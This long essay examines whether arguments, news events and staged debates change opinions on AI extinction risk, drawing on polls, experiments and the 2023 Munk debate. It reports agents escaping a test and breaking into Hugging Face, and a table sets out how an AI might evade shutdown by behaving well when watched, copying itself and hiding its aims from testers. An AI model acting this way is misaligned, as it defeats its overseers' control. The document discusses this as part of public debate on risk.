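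In the first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who answered, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If raising and lowering were equally likely, such a lopsided result would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments from a later poll, the estimates rose overall.

We would expect this if the arguments don't hold up against the objections, but the format also favoured the objections, which came last and had no replies. A reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, and wondered whether that would reverse the result again. If it did, the poll would mainly show that people lean towards whatever they read last.

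One of the eleven texts was a decoy. It opened like the others, promising to argue that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. Grace thought this counted against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise. A kinder reading is that people may have found the claim about music convincing because it is plausible, without seeing any threat in it. The decoy was among the three worst texts at raising estimates, which supports this reading a little.

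The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. That surprised Grace, since people who warn about AI often cite experts. But the text gave 5 per cent as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction, while respondents' initial estimates had a median of 11 per cent and an average of 24 per cent. Another reader pointed out that a typical respondent who trusted the experts should therefore have lowered their estimate. The result is at least as good evidence that people defer to experts as that they ignore them.

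The texts that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to make catastrophic weapons or events moving too fast to manage. Texts that described AI systems as a rival species or as capable agents with the wrong goals ranked lower. The public may therefore find a disaster caused by people with powerful tools easier to believe than premise 4 of the AI risk argument, that AI systems themselves would seek power. But each text had only about 45 readers, so luck could account for much of the ranking.

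Grace calls the survey a "small and scrappy poll" without careful analysis or error checking, and some of the answers support this description. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. People who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates than people who typed a number, perhaps because a button marked "less than 1 per cent" made a low answer seem normal. Estimates that depend on the answer format are hardly settled beliefs, so a text that shifts them by a percentage point or two has not changed anyone's mind in the ordinary sense.

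### Headlines, stories and messengers

Three larger experiments, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, give a clearer answer. A total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, summarises the main result: reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms.

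Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so reading them must have caused the difference in concern. The headlines did not provoke a general backlash. But a headline contains no premises, so participants became more concerned without hearing the argument. This result is at least as consistent with people taking their cue from what others seem to find alarming as with their having lacked a sound explanation.

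The result also counts against the Distraction Argument, at least for individual readers. The review points out that talk of extinction could still affect what institutions fund and regulate, since a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between issues in a way that a newspaper reader does not. Swoboda and colleagues are also cautious about the evidence on institutions. Investment in AI rose at about the same time as talk of existential risk, but they think ChatGPT may have caused both.

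Stories seem to work differently from arguments. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants read a story about an AI system in healthcare, others read the story and discussed it, and a control group did neither. All then listed harms the system might cause. Nearly four fifths of the control group's answers concerned damage to health, loss of a service or invasion of privacy. Answers from the group that discussed the story were spread far more widely, and only that group mentioned political harms, cultural harms or violence.

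The researchers measured this spread with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are divided more evenly among more categories. It was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for those who only read a story and 3.70 for those who also discussed it, equivalent to answers divided evenly among about 5, 8 and 13 categories. Discussion therefore increased the spread more than reading did. But participants who listed more kinds of harm did not necessarily think any of them more likely. A vivid story of an AI takeover might likewise help someone understand what people who worry about AI have in mind without convincing them that it will happen.

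Researchers know much less about how the messenger affects persuasion. Experiments by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand on party leaders suggest that political camps matter less than the third explanation implies, but they concerned other political issues. A direct test would show everyone the same text about AI risk, attributed to Bengio, a chief executive or a politician. If people protect their camp, the politician's name should make the text more persuasive to one party and less persuasive to the other. The text should be least persuasive to both parties under the chief executive's name if people suspect marketing.

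Nearly all experiments in which people read an argument, including Field's on AI experts, measure their opinions within minutes. A second questionnaire a month later would show whether any effect lasts. Some recent experiments use conversations with chatbots instead of fixed texts, so people can raise their own objections.

### Whether arguing hardens sceptics

People are often advised not to argue with sceptics, on the grounds that arguing only entrenches them. Psychologists use the term "backfire effect" for cases where people who receive evidence against a belief come to hold it more strongly. This claim goes further than saying that people resist evidence, since resistance leaves a belief unchanged.

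*When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, did much to popularise the idea. They gave students an invented news report that quoted President Bush on the danger that Iraq could have passed weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Some versions added that inspectors had found none. Conservatives who read this correction agreed more strongly than other conservatives that Iraq had possessed the weapons just before the invasion.

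The wording of the question may partly explain why the correction backfired among conservatives. The statement that participants judged also claimed that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons before American troops arrived. A conservative could fully believe the inspectors and still agree with the statement, because it explains why they found nothing. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test with other students, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives in general, although a correction about tax cuts did.

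Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose divisive issues, where the effect should have appeared, but none of the corrections backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts, including those whose politics gave them a reason not to.

In a later joint study, the four researchers corrected false claims that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him barely changed. People can evidently accept a fact without changing their broader opinion. Someone could likewise concede that an AI system resisted being switched off in a test and remain as relaxed about AI as before.

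These experiments tested corrections of checkable statements, so their results don't apply directly to the AI risk argument, which is partly a forecast. Still, there is little reason to expect that a civil argument will make sceptics more sceptical. The 15 per cent who lowered their estimates in the AI Impacts poll are not an example of this, since respondents changed their answers in both directions for no obvious reason. There is better evidence that insulting people can increase their commitment to a position, as Velez and Liu found. Likewise, optimists are unlikely to frighten concerned people further by explaining the reasons for calm, but might do so by calling them a cult.

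### Public opinion before the summer of 2026

Surveys that repeat a question can show whether opinion changed as events happened. Our World in Data points out that most polls on AI cover only a single point in time, and that comparable figures over a long period are rare.

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. It asked 1,989 the same question that November (YouGov, 2023).

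MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024 and YouGov (2025) those for 2025, from samples of about 1,100.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, although AI systems improved greatly. If people had been treating each advance as evidence for premise 1, concern should have risen. The first poll took place within two weeks of the letter calling for a pause in AI experiments, when AI was widely covered in the news, so the fall may reflect fading attention. It may also reflect experience, since millions of people began using chatbots and nothing terrible happened to them. The six-point rise in 2025 is less certain, because each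 of those polls has a margin of error of about four points, so a difference of that size is only just larger than chance would usually produce.

The question of how concerned people are about "the possibility" of extinction is ambiguous, because some people will report how likely they think extinction is and others how bad it would be.

Other polls show different patterns. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. When the Pew Research Center asked about AI in daily life, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, and the figure hardly moved after that (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). ChatGPT spread between those two surveys, but the open letters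 also appeared then, so the jump could be a response to an event, to an argument or to both.

Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent by June 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 per cent. The rise among young adults is more likely due to worry about jobs than about extinction, since 73 per cent of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. Concern about AI can therefore grow without anyone becoming more persuaded of the AI risk argument.

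People who use AI more often have been more worried about extinction. YouGov found in 2023 that 63 per cent of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used it. The late 2024 poll found a similar pattern: 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. These results fit the view that sceptics lack exposure, although, as in Field's survey, people may have been worried before they learned about AI.

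The clearest comparison of researchers' views is between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date by which respondents gave machines even odds of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent in both surveys. The arrival of ChatGPT apparently changed what many researchers believed about premise 1 without changing their overall estimate of the danger, as we would expect if the fifth explanation were right. However, the two surveys reached largely different people, and the median could have stayed the same even if some individuals raised their estimates and others lowered theirs.

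### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to understand how the test would score them.

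The incident supports premise 3 and part of premise 4, because the agents attacked another company without being told to, in pursuit of a goal connected with the test. It is mixed evidence for premise 5, that people would fail to stop such systems. Neither company knew at first what was happening, but people found out, and OpenAI contained the agents. A sceptic who always expected engineers to catch misbehaviour early could consider the episode worrying or reassuring.

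Answers to one poll question barely changed after the break-in. In early October 2026, 62 per cent of registered voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that roughly the same share had said so in August 2025. Perhaps most people who could easily believe this already did, because they had heard about machines escaping control from films, and the news confirmed what they assumed.

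The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a small change on another Reuters/Ipsos question. The share of Americans who think AI affects society for the worse rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. With 1,277 people in the September poll, sampling error alone could produce a three-point change. Each poll would need about 4,000 people to detect a real change of that size reliably. The August poll was also taken after the break-in, so the increase since then cannot be an immediate reaction to it.

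A third comparison suggests that liberals and conservatives responded differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while 44 per cent of conservatives were, down from 45. It is hard to see why evidence alone would have moved only one side. One plausible reason is that people followed their political leaders, since President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But these figures don't show when in those three years the change happened, and it may have begun before the break-in or before Trump spoke.

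That gap is wider than earlier polls on the parties suggested, and other polls from the autumn also suggest a wider gap. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. But in one poll, the same share of each party, 17 per cent, gave the most extreme answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

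That last figure comes from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reports a survey for Politico. Comparing it with other polls from the same few weeks shows how much the results depend on wording. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports another.

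| What respondents agreed to | Date in 2026 | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | October | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant risk of it | September | 37% | The Blaze |
| The same, including those who see a moderate risk | September | 63% | The Blaze |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | October | 62% | CNA |
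| AI could threaten human survival | October | Almost three in four | International Business Times |

The questions differ, so comparing the 43 per cent from June 2025 with the first or last row doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The comparison with the first row would suggest that fear of extinction had fallen, and the one with the last row that it had soared.

The ABC poll hints at how people interpreted the summer's news. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. The break-in showed that AI systems can hack, and people may have concluded only that. Without answers to the same question from before July, though, we can't tell how many already believed it.

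Polls like these could also miss real changes among informed sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median sceptic expected their estimate of the risk to reach only 1 per cent even after a much more alarming discovery than the break-in. Someone with that estimate would probably still tell a pollster that they did not think the risk of extinction was high.

### Why before-and-after polls cannot show the cause

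Even a large and well-measured rise in worry after July would not show that the break-in caused it, because other events may have contributed. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and another scientist there put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. The heads of the leading companies then called for slower development, and 69 per cent of respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news of those calls. The Politico survey took place in the middle of these events. Worry rose in Britain too, but YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared about two months after the break-in and after a week of such warnings.

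These later events are partly arguments. When someone resigns, for example, the public hears that person's reasons for being afraid. If opinion moved in September, some people were responding to what the agents had done, others to what respected insiders said about it, and others to seeing everybody talk about the subject. The explanations differ over which of these influences changes minds, and a national percentage doesn't separate them.

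Opinion was also changing before July. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that by March 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. In the same surveys, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). If the 11-point increase had continued at the same rate, about one point a month, a September poll would have found about six points more pessimism than the March poll, even if no agent had broken into anything.

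Researchers can do better in two ways. If a large survey is already under way when news breaks, they can compare people who happened to answer just before with those who answered just after, which leaves only a few days for other causes to interfere. They can also run an experiment now, by reminding a random half of respondents about the break-in before asking everyone how likely AI is to escape human control. This would measure the effect of thinking about the incident rather than of first hearing about it, and people who already knew the story well might not react. But it would separate the effect of the incident from the effects of the resignation, the election campaign and everything else that both halves had lived through.

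Interviewing the same people repeatedly would also help. A poll result that stays at 62 per cent could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that one voter in ten became worried and another in ten stopped worrying. In the second case, researchers could ask the people who changed their minds why they did.

### Concern, priority and action

People can accept that AI might destroy humanity and still consider other issues, such as food prices, more important. In a poll reported by The Argument in mid-2026, about a quarter of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent placed it among their two most important issues. This can be rational, since someone may doubt that the government can do anything about AI, or see it as one of several threats to humanity. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 44 per cent thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 per cent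 said the same of nuclear weapons and 62 per cent of an act of God.

People generally worry more about jobs than about extinction. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, 22 points more than thought it could endanger humankind. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his first concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He added that he could do nothing to control what happened. A better argument for premise 4 would make no difference to him, because he doubts his ability to affect the danger more than he doubts the danger itself.

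An event may change how much people care about a belief they already hold. The Argument's political data director compared the politics of AI with the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had shown for years that ending the right was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Something similar may have begun with AI. The share of voters who think AI could endanger humankind has hardly changed in a year, yet CNA describes AI as a significant issue in the campaign for the November elections.

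Worry about AI does not always lead to support for restricting it, and support varies with how strict the policy is. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but very few want to stop AI development completely. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing it down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. In the Politico survey, 48 per cent supported a pause and 31 per cent opposed it. People also want things that may conflict. Asked to choose, 73 per cent of Reuters/Ipsos respondents put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries, while most CBS respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

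Telling a pollster that one favours a pause requires no sacrifice, so even these figures are not evidence of action. Such evidence would include voting for a candidate because of AI, giving up a useful product, or turning down a well-paid job.

Employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Signing such a letter may annoy an employer, so it is good evidence that some people inside the companies want to slow down, but it isn't good evidence that the summer's events changed their minds. The list of names doesn't show how many colleagues declined to sign, and someone could sign out of concern about cyberattacks or jobs while believing the chance of extinction is below 1 per cent.

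Trump's response shows that politicians can act before their beliefs change, not only afterwards. In September he met the heads of several technology companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety agreement that includes independent auditors but sets no penalty for companies that break it. He had not announced any change of mind about the danger, and a politician facing an election in which most voters want more regulation has a reason to sign such an agreement whatever he believes.

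## What goes wrong in staged debates

A public debate with a vote before and after looks like a good test of whether arguments change minds. Munk Debates, a Canadian charity, held the best-known one on AI risk in front of a sold-out hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023, according to its *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

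### A swing of three points

Before the speeches, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. When the electronic voting failed at the end, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, asked for a show of hands, provisionally called the debate a draw and promised everyone a ballot by email. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first gave the final vote as 61 to 39, but a reader later supplied the full tally of 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the organisers name the side that gains votes as the winner, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

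Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. But the votes show only a net shift of three points towards the sceptics. That could mean 3 per cent moved to the sceptics and nobody moved the other way, or that 20 per cent moved to the sceptics and 17 per cent moved away.

The swing could also have come from people changing their minds for reasons unrelated to the arguments. If one person in ten on each side switched more or less at random, the motion would lose 6.7 points and gain only 3.3, because the side that starts ahead has more voters to lose. It would end at 63.6 per cent, which rounds to the actual result.

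It is even possible that nobody changed their mind. Von Wendt points out that we don't know how many people returned the emailed ballot. Out of 1,000 people, 670 would have supported the motion at first and 330 opposed it. If half the supporters and 57 per cent of the opponents sent in a second vote without changing sides, the count would be 335 to 188, or 64 per cent in favour.

The people in the hall had also bought tickets to hear about AI and existential threats, so they were not typical Canadians. The debate came three months after the letter calling for a pause and weeks after the statement on extinction, so many of them had probably heard the warnings but not a prepared case against them. People tend to learn more from the case that is new to them. One sceptic who commented on von Wendt's post moved the other way, towards Bengio, despite thinking that LeCun and Mitchell made the best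 points, because those points were already familiar. At the Harvard book event in 2026, where the main speaker was on the concerned side, most of those who changed their estimates became more worried.

The voters were also not all answering the same question. One closing speaker told the audience that even a small chance of disaster should count as an existential threat, while Mitchell argued that there was no such threat in the foreseeable future. Two people who put the risk at 2 per cent could reasonably have voted on opposite sides.

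### How the speakers talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, listed five ways the two sides talked past each other. He sides firmly with Bengio and Tegmark, and thinks AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction in the next 50 years, but he criticises all four speakers and the moderator. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, shows roughly what the speakers said on stage. The Hub published the interviews Griffiths recorded with them beforehand.

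One confusion was over whether to count future safety work when judging the threat. LeCun told Griffiths that if it turns out that AI can't be made safe, "we're just not going to build it". On stage, Bengio answered this sort of reassurance by saying that anyone who proposes a solution has admitted there is a problem. Byrnes compares the dispute to one about fires. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outsider may think the danger is small, but it is small partly because the fire chief worries about it every day. He thinks this confusion harmed the debate only a little.

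The speakers also kept returning to when dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. Mitchell said that people had predicted dangerous superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s and been wrong, and Tegmark later asked his opponents how likely machines were to replace people at most tasks within 20 years. The motion mentioned neither a date nor a type of AI. Byrnes writes that if astronomers found a huge meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He complains that Bengio came close to conceding that the risk matters only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. If Bengio gave that impression, it was a slip, because he had told Griffiths that people should start work on the problem whether they had three years or thirty.

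Both sides also made arguments that relied partly on association. Mitchell compared restricting AI over speculative dangers to halting vaccines over unfounded fears. Bengio compared AI companies to fossil fuel companies that hid the damage they did. Both comparisons contain an argument, Mitchell's that excessive caution does harm and Bengio's that what is profitable for a company may be bad for the public. But they also encourage listeners to associate the other side with people they already dislike. Byrnes thinks this is probably a good way to win a debate but a bad way to find out what is true.

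The shift from discussing the risk to discussing policy probably did more damage. Tegmark's side argued that AI companies should have to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug companies do. The other side argued that the risk was negligible, so development could continue under ordinary regulation, without a pause. A listener could accept either policy without learning whether the risk exists. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent may oppose a pause because other countries would carry on, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent may still want safety tests because they are cheap. Byrnes thinks alcoholism is a serious problem but doesn't want Prohibition back, and he mildly opposed a proposed ban on training the largest models. When speakers treat belief in the risk as support for a ban, people who dislike bans have a reason to attack the premises behind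 that belief.

Mitchell opened and closed with the Distraction Argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Byrnes answered that this assumes the motion is false without showing it, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would deserve attention even if it did distract from something else. One of his readers objected that priorities matter, and imagined a government spending billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting causes that would save far more people. Byrnes agreed that people have to choose where to put their money and careers, but said the right choice depends on how likely extinction is, which the speakers should have been discussing. He also suspected that the quarrel was partly over status, since drawing attention to a cause raises the standing of the people associated with it.

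Byrnes then looked for the cruxes. LeCun's reassurance rested on a design he called objective-driven AI, in which the system's behaviour has to satisfy goals and safety limits that its makers build in. He told Griffiths that nobody had built it yet, "so we don't know if it works", but also that he had a solution and wasn't worried. Byrnes thinks a system built this way would pursue its own interests without caring about people, and he explained why in a separate technical post. If LeCun is right about the design, premise 3 of the AI risk argument fails, at least for systems that use it. The audience might have learned more from a whole evening on that design than they did from the debate.

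Byrnes thinks much of his disagreement with Mitchell is about confidence. Like Mitchell, he doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, but he doesn't think anyone can be 99 per cent sure that the whole field is more than 30 years away from it. He counts 30 years as the foreseeable future because people plan that far ahead for the climate and for roads.

### A sceptic's account of the same evening

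Tim Scarfe and David Foster reviewed the debate from the sceptical side on the podcast MLST. They agreed with Mitchell that stories about malevolent or misguided superintelligence are speculation with no support from existing AI. They thought Tegmark had given no credible account of how AI would wipe people out, and that Bengio had no evidence that machines would come to want to preserve themselves. They also criticised LeCun, who argued their side, for being too general about what current systems lack and why nobody should fear superintelligence soon.

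The criticism of Tegmark is fair if he didn't explain why people would fail to stop a dangerous system, since premise 5 needs that explanation. But Scarfe and Foster also fault the speakers for not showing that today's AI is an existential threat, which neither Bengio nor Tegmark had claimed. Bengio had told Griffiths that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. Scarfe and Foster therefore repeat a confusion Byrnes describes, by replacing the question of what AI research may lead to with the question of what it has already produced.

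The two MLST podcasters fault the speakers for discussing possibilities instead of probabilities. Byrnes, despite his opposite sympathies, has the same complaint, and thinks the important question is whether the chance of extinction is more like 10 per cent or one in a gazillion. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Mitchell said only that it was very low. Even when a speaker did give a number, it could be misunderstood. Von Wendt, who had followed the debate closely enough to tabulate everyone's position, recorded Bengio as putting the existential risk at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio wrote to explain that the figure was for superhuman AI, which is only premise 1 of the chain, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

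### Short objections and long answers

In the 93-minute recording of the Toronto debate, each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements (Munk Debates, *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*, 2023). If the speakers split the discussion equally, each had about 19 minutes before the closing statements. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project spent 80 hours on the same subject.

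Short turns favour whoever can rely on what the audience already believes. An audience can follow Mitchell's point that people have always feared new technology (one of Krueger's rules of thumb) without an explanation, but it needs one for the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off.

LeCun told Griffiths that while systems are still weak, "we can run the program or turn it off". The table gives an invented answer to the general objection that people can switch AI off. It includes word counts and speaking times for both the objection and the answer, assuming that both people speak at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute.

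| What the speaker says | Words | Seconds since starting to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Objection: We can run the program or turn it off. | 9 | 4 |
| Answer: Almost any task fails if the machine doing it is switched off, so a machine that plans ahead has a reason to avoid that, even if it fears nothing. | 29 | 12 |
| It need not fight anyone. It could behave well while we are watching, so that nobody sees a reason to switch it off. | 23 | 21 |
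| If it can reach other computers, it could also leave copies there, and then switching off the first machine would change nothing. | 22 | 30 |
| By then hospitals, banks and power stations might depend on it, so switching it off would do harm of its own, and people would hesitate. | 25 | 40 |
| Its makers would try to train all this out of it, but they mostly test what it does, and a machine that hides its aims might pass. | 27 | 50 |

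The answer takes 14 times as long as the objection and still leaves out how likely any of these steps is. An opponent could also make another short objection to each step, such as "then keep it off the internet". If an opponent objected once to each of the five steps, and each reply took another 50 seconds, the replies alone would take more than four minutes, too long for a three-minute rebuttal. Bengio's actual answer, when Griffiths asked why an AI system would want to harm people, was about 220 words long, or nearly a minute and a half at the same pace. Bengio covered self-preservation and the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, but said little about how a system would keep people from switching it off.

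The same problem can work against sceptics. LeCun's longer argument about switching systems off was that engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox, and make them smarter only as the engineers learn to control them. That is a serious objection to premise 5, but his nine words leave most of it out. People on the concerned side have short lines too. "Can you prove it's safe?" takes about two seconds to say, but a sceptic who answers honestly has to explain why nobody can prove that about any technology, and then why the risk is small anyway.

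Some formats leave even less time. Liron Shapira, who campaigns on AI risk, appeared on a debate show in April 2024 and published highlights with a timed transcript in *Liron Goes on Jubilee's Middle Ground to Debate AI Extinction!* He asked what mental skill people would keep that AI could never match. The answer was "We have emotions. We care," and he began his reply two seconds later. His longest turn lasted 55 seconds. He filled it with comparisons to a rocket launch, the first nuclear bomb and a volcanic mass extinction, and never explained why an AI system would escape control. The next speaker replied that nuclear energy has good uses too. Shapira had enough time to give the whole answer in the table, but his comparison to the bomb had changed the subject to nuclear power.

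### Analogies and teammates

In Toronto too, analogies often took the place of premises. LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, a long and difficult engineering project that succeeded. Tegmark compared AI to weapons, whose "blast radius" has grown from that of a rock to that of a nuclear bomb. Engineers could improve jet engines because people survived the early failures and learned from them, whereas Tegmark's comparison suggests that a single failure might be too many. Premise 5 is largely about whether people can learn from failures of advanced AI, so each analogy depends on an answer to the question that divides the two speakers. Analogies can still help an audience understand a speaker, provided somebody then asks where the comparison fails.

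Speakers who want to win also have no reason to examine their own side's disagreements. LeCun thought human-level AI might come within 5 to 20 years and that engineers would make it safe. Mitchell thought it would not arrive in the foreseeable future. If LeCun was right about the timing, Mitchell's main reason for calm was wrong. People trying to find the truth together would have tried to work out who was right, but as teammates they could each win votes from a different part of the audience.

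Von Wendt suspected that the disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell helped their side, because LeCun could appear moderate, standing between Mitchell's complete rejection of the risk and his opponents' alarm. He concluded that his own side should try the same tactic, for instance by pairing Bengio with Eliezer Yudkowsky so that Bengio would seem moderate. This might well win votes, but it would not give the audience any better reason to believe the motion. Von Wendt also advised speakers to explain why familiar objections are misleading, which would help an audience judge the argument.

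Audiences who vote on the night of a debate usually have to judge a confident forecast by how it sounds, so a bold speaker can benefit from one long before anyone knows whether it was correct. LeCun told Griffiths that language models like ChatGPT would disappear within five years because developers would replace them with more controllable systems. The prediction is clear enough to check, but as of October 2026 it still has more than a year and a half to run.

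Arguments over definitions can also recur from one debate to the next. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, much of an earlier podcast debate was about the word "intelligence". Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. In Toronto she similarly said that a machine cannot be smarter than people in every way and still lack common sense. As one of von Wendt's readers pointed out, a machine might understand what people want and not care. That reply doesn't show that such machines are likely, but it moves the discussion from the meaning of "intelligence" to premise 3.

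### Debating after real incidents

Some later debates have corrected particular faults. In Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Tegmark argued for banning the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and Ball, a policy researcher, argued against the ban. Because the motion was openly about policy, nobody could shift from risk to policy unnoticed. But it still combined the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous with the question of whether to ban it. A listener who thought superintelligence could kill everyone might still oppose the ban as unenforceable, and a simple "no" would hide their view of the risk.

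At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira split his case into three claims: that superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be deadly even if they succeeded. Challengers debated him on one claim at a time. This is a clear improvement on Toronto, because someone who doubts the timing can say so without appearing to deny the other two claims. The audience voted on when to replace the challenger, so its votes don't show whether anyone found the claims more believable. The debate took place a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

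Incidents like that one could improve debates, because people can investigate what happened. In 2023 Mitchell complained to Griffiths about reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. She had looked into the story and found that a human was guiding the model and doing all the typing. That was a good objection to an anecdote, but it would be much harder to make about the break-in of July 2026, since nobody had told those agents to attack.

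But debaters can easily bring the old misunderstandings to the new facts. Those who disagree over whether the agents' escape or their containment matters more are repeating the argument about the fire chief. Others could use the break-in to demand a pause, or object that the real danger is ordinary hacking.

The promotion of debates has not become more careful either. The blog seemorerocks, in *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*, reposted the description of an undated programme in which Yampolskiy faces Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI. Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9 per cent. Chowdhury calls such predictions unscientific and a distraction from real dangers, much as Mitchell did in Toronto. The title leads viewers to expect a loss of temper, although the topics include whether AI agents can break out of a sandbox, a question that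 the events of July 2026 have answered.

The clearest evidence from after the summer's incidents is Steven Pinker's refusal to debate Scott Alexander about AI. Alexander had challenged him publicly, and podcasters and debating societies had offered to host. Pinker said that such debates are confrontational and do not seek the truth, and sent an open letter with his arguments instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about the format and offered to answer his arguments in writing, where neither would have to stop after three minutes. But first he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

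## What makes debate on AI risk better

Pinker and Alexander agreed that a live debate was a poor way to settle their differences over AI. Debating in writing removes only the time limit, and people can still misread and insult each other. To judge whether one way of arguing is better than another, we need measures that don't assume either side is right about the risk.

### Four measures that favour neither side

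| Measure | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Each side can state the other's case | Each speaker summarises the opposing view, and the opponent says whether the summary is fair |
| Speakers name their cruxes | Each says what would change their answer to the main question, and by how much |
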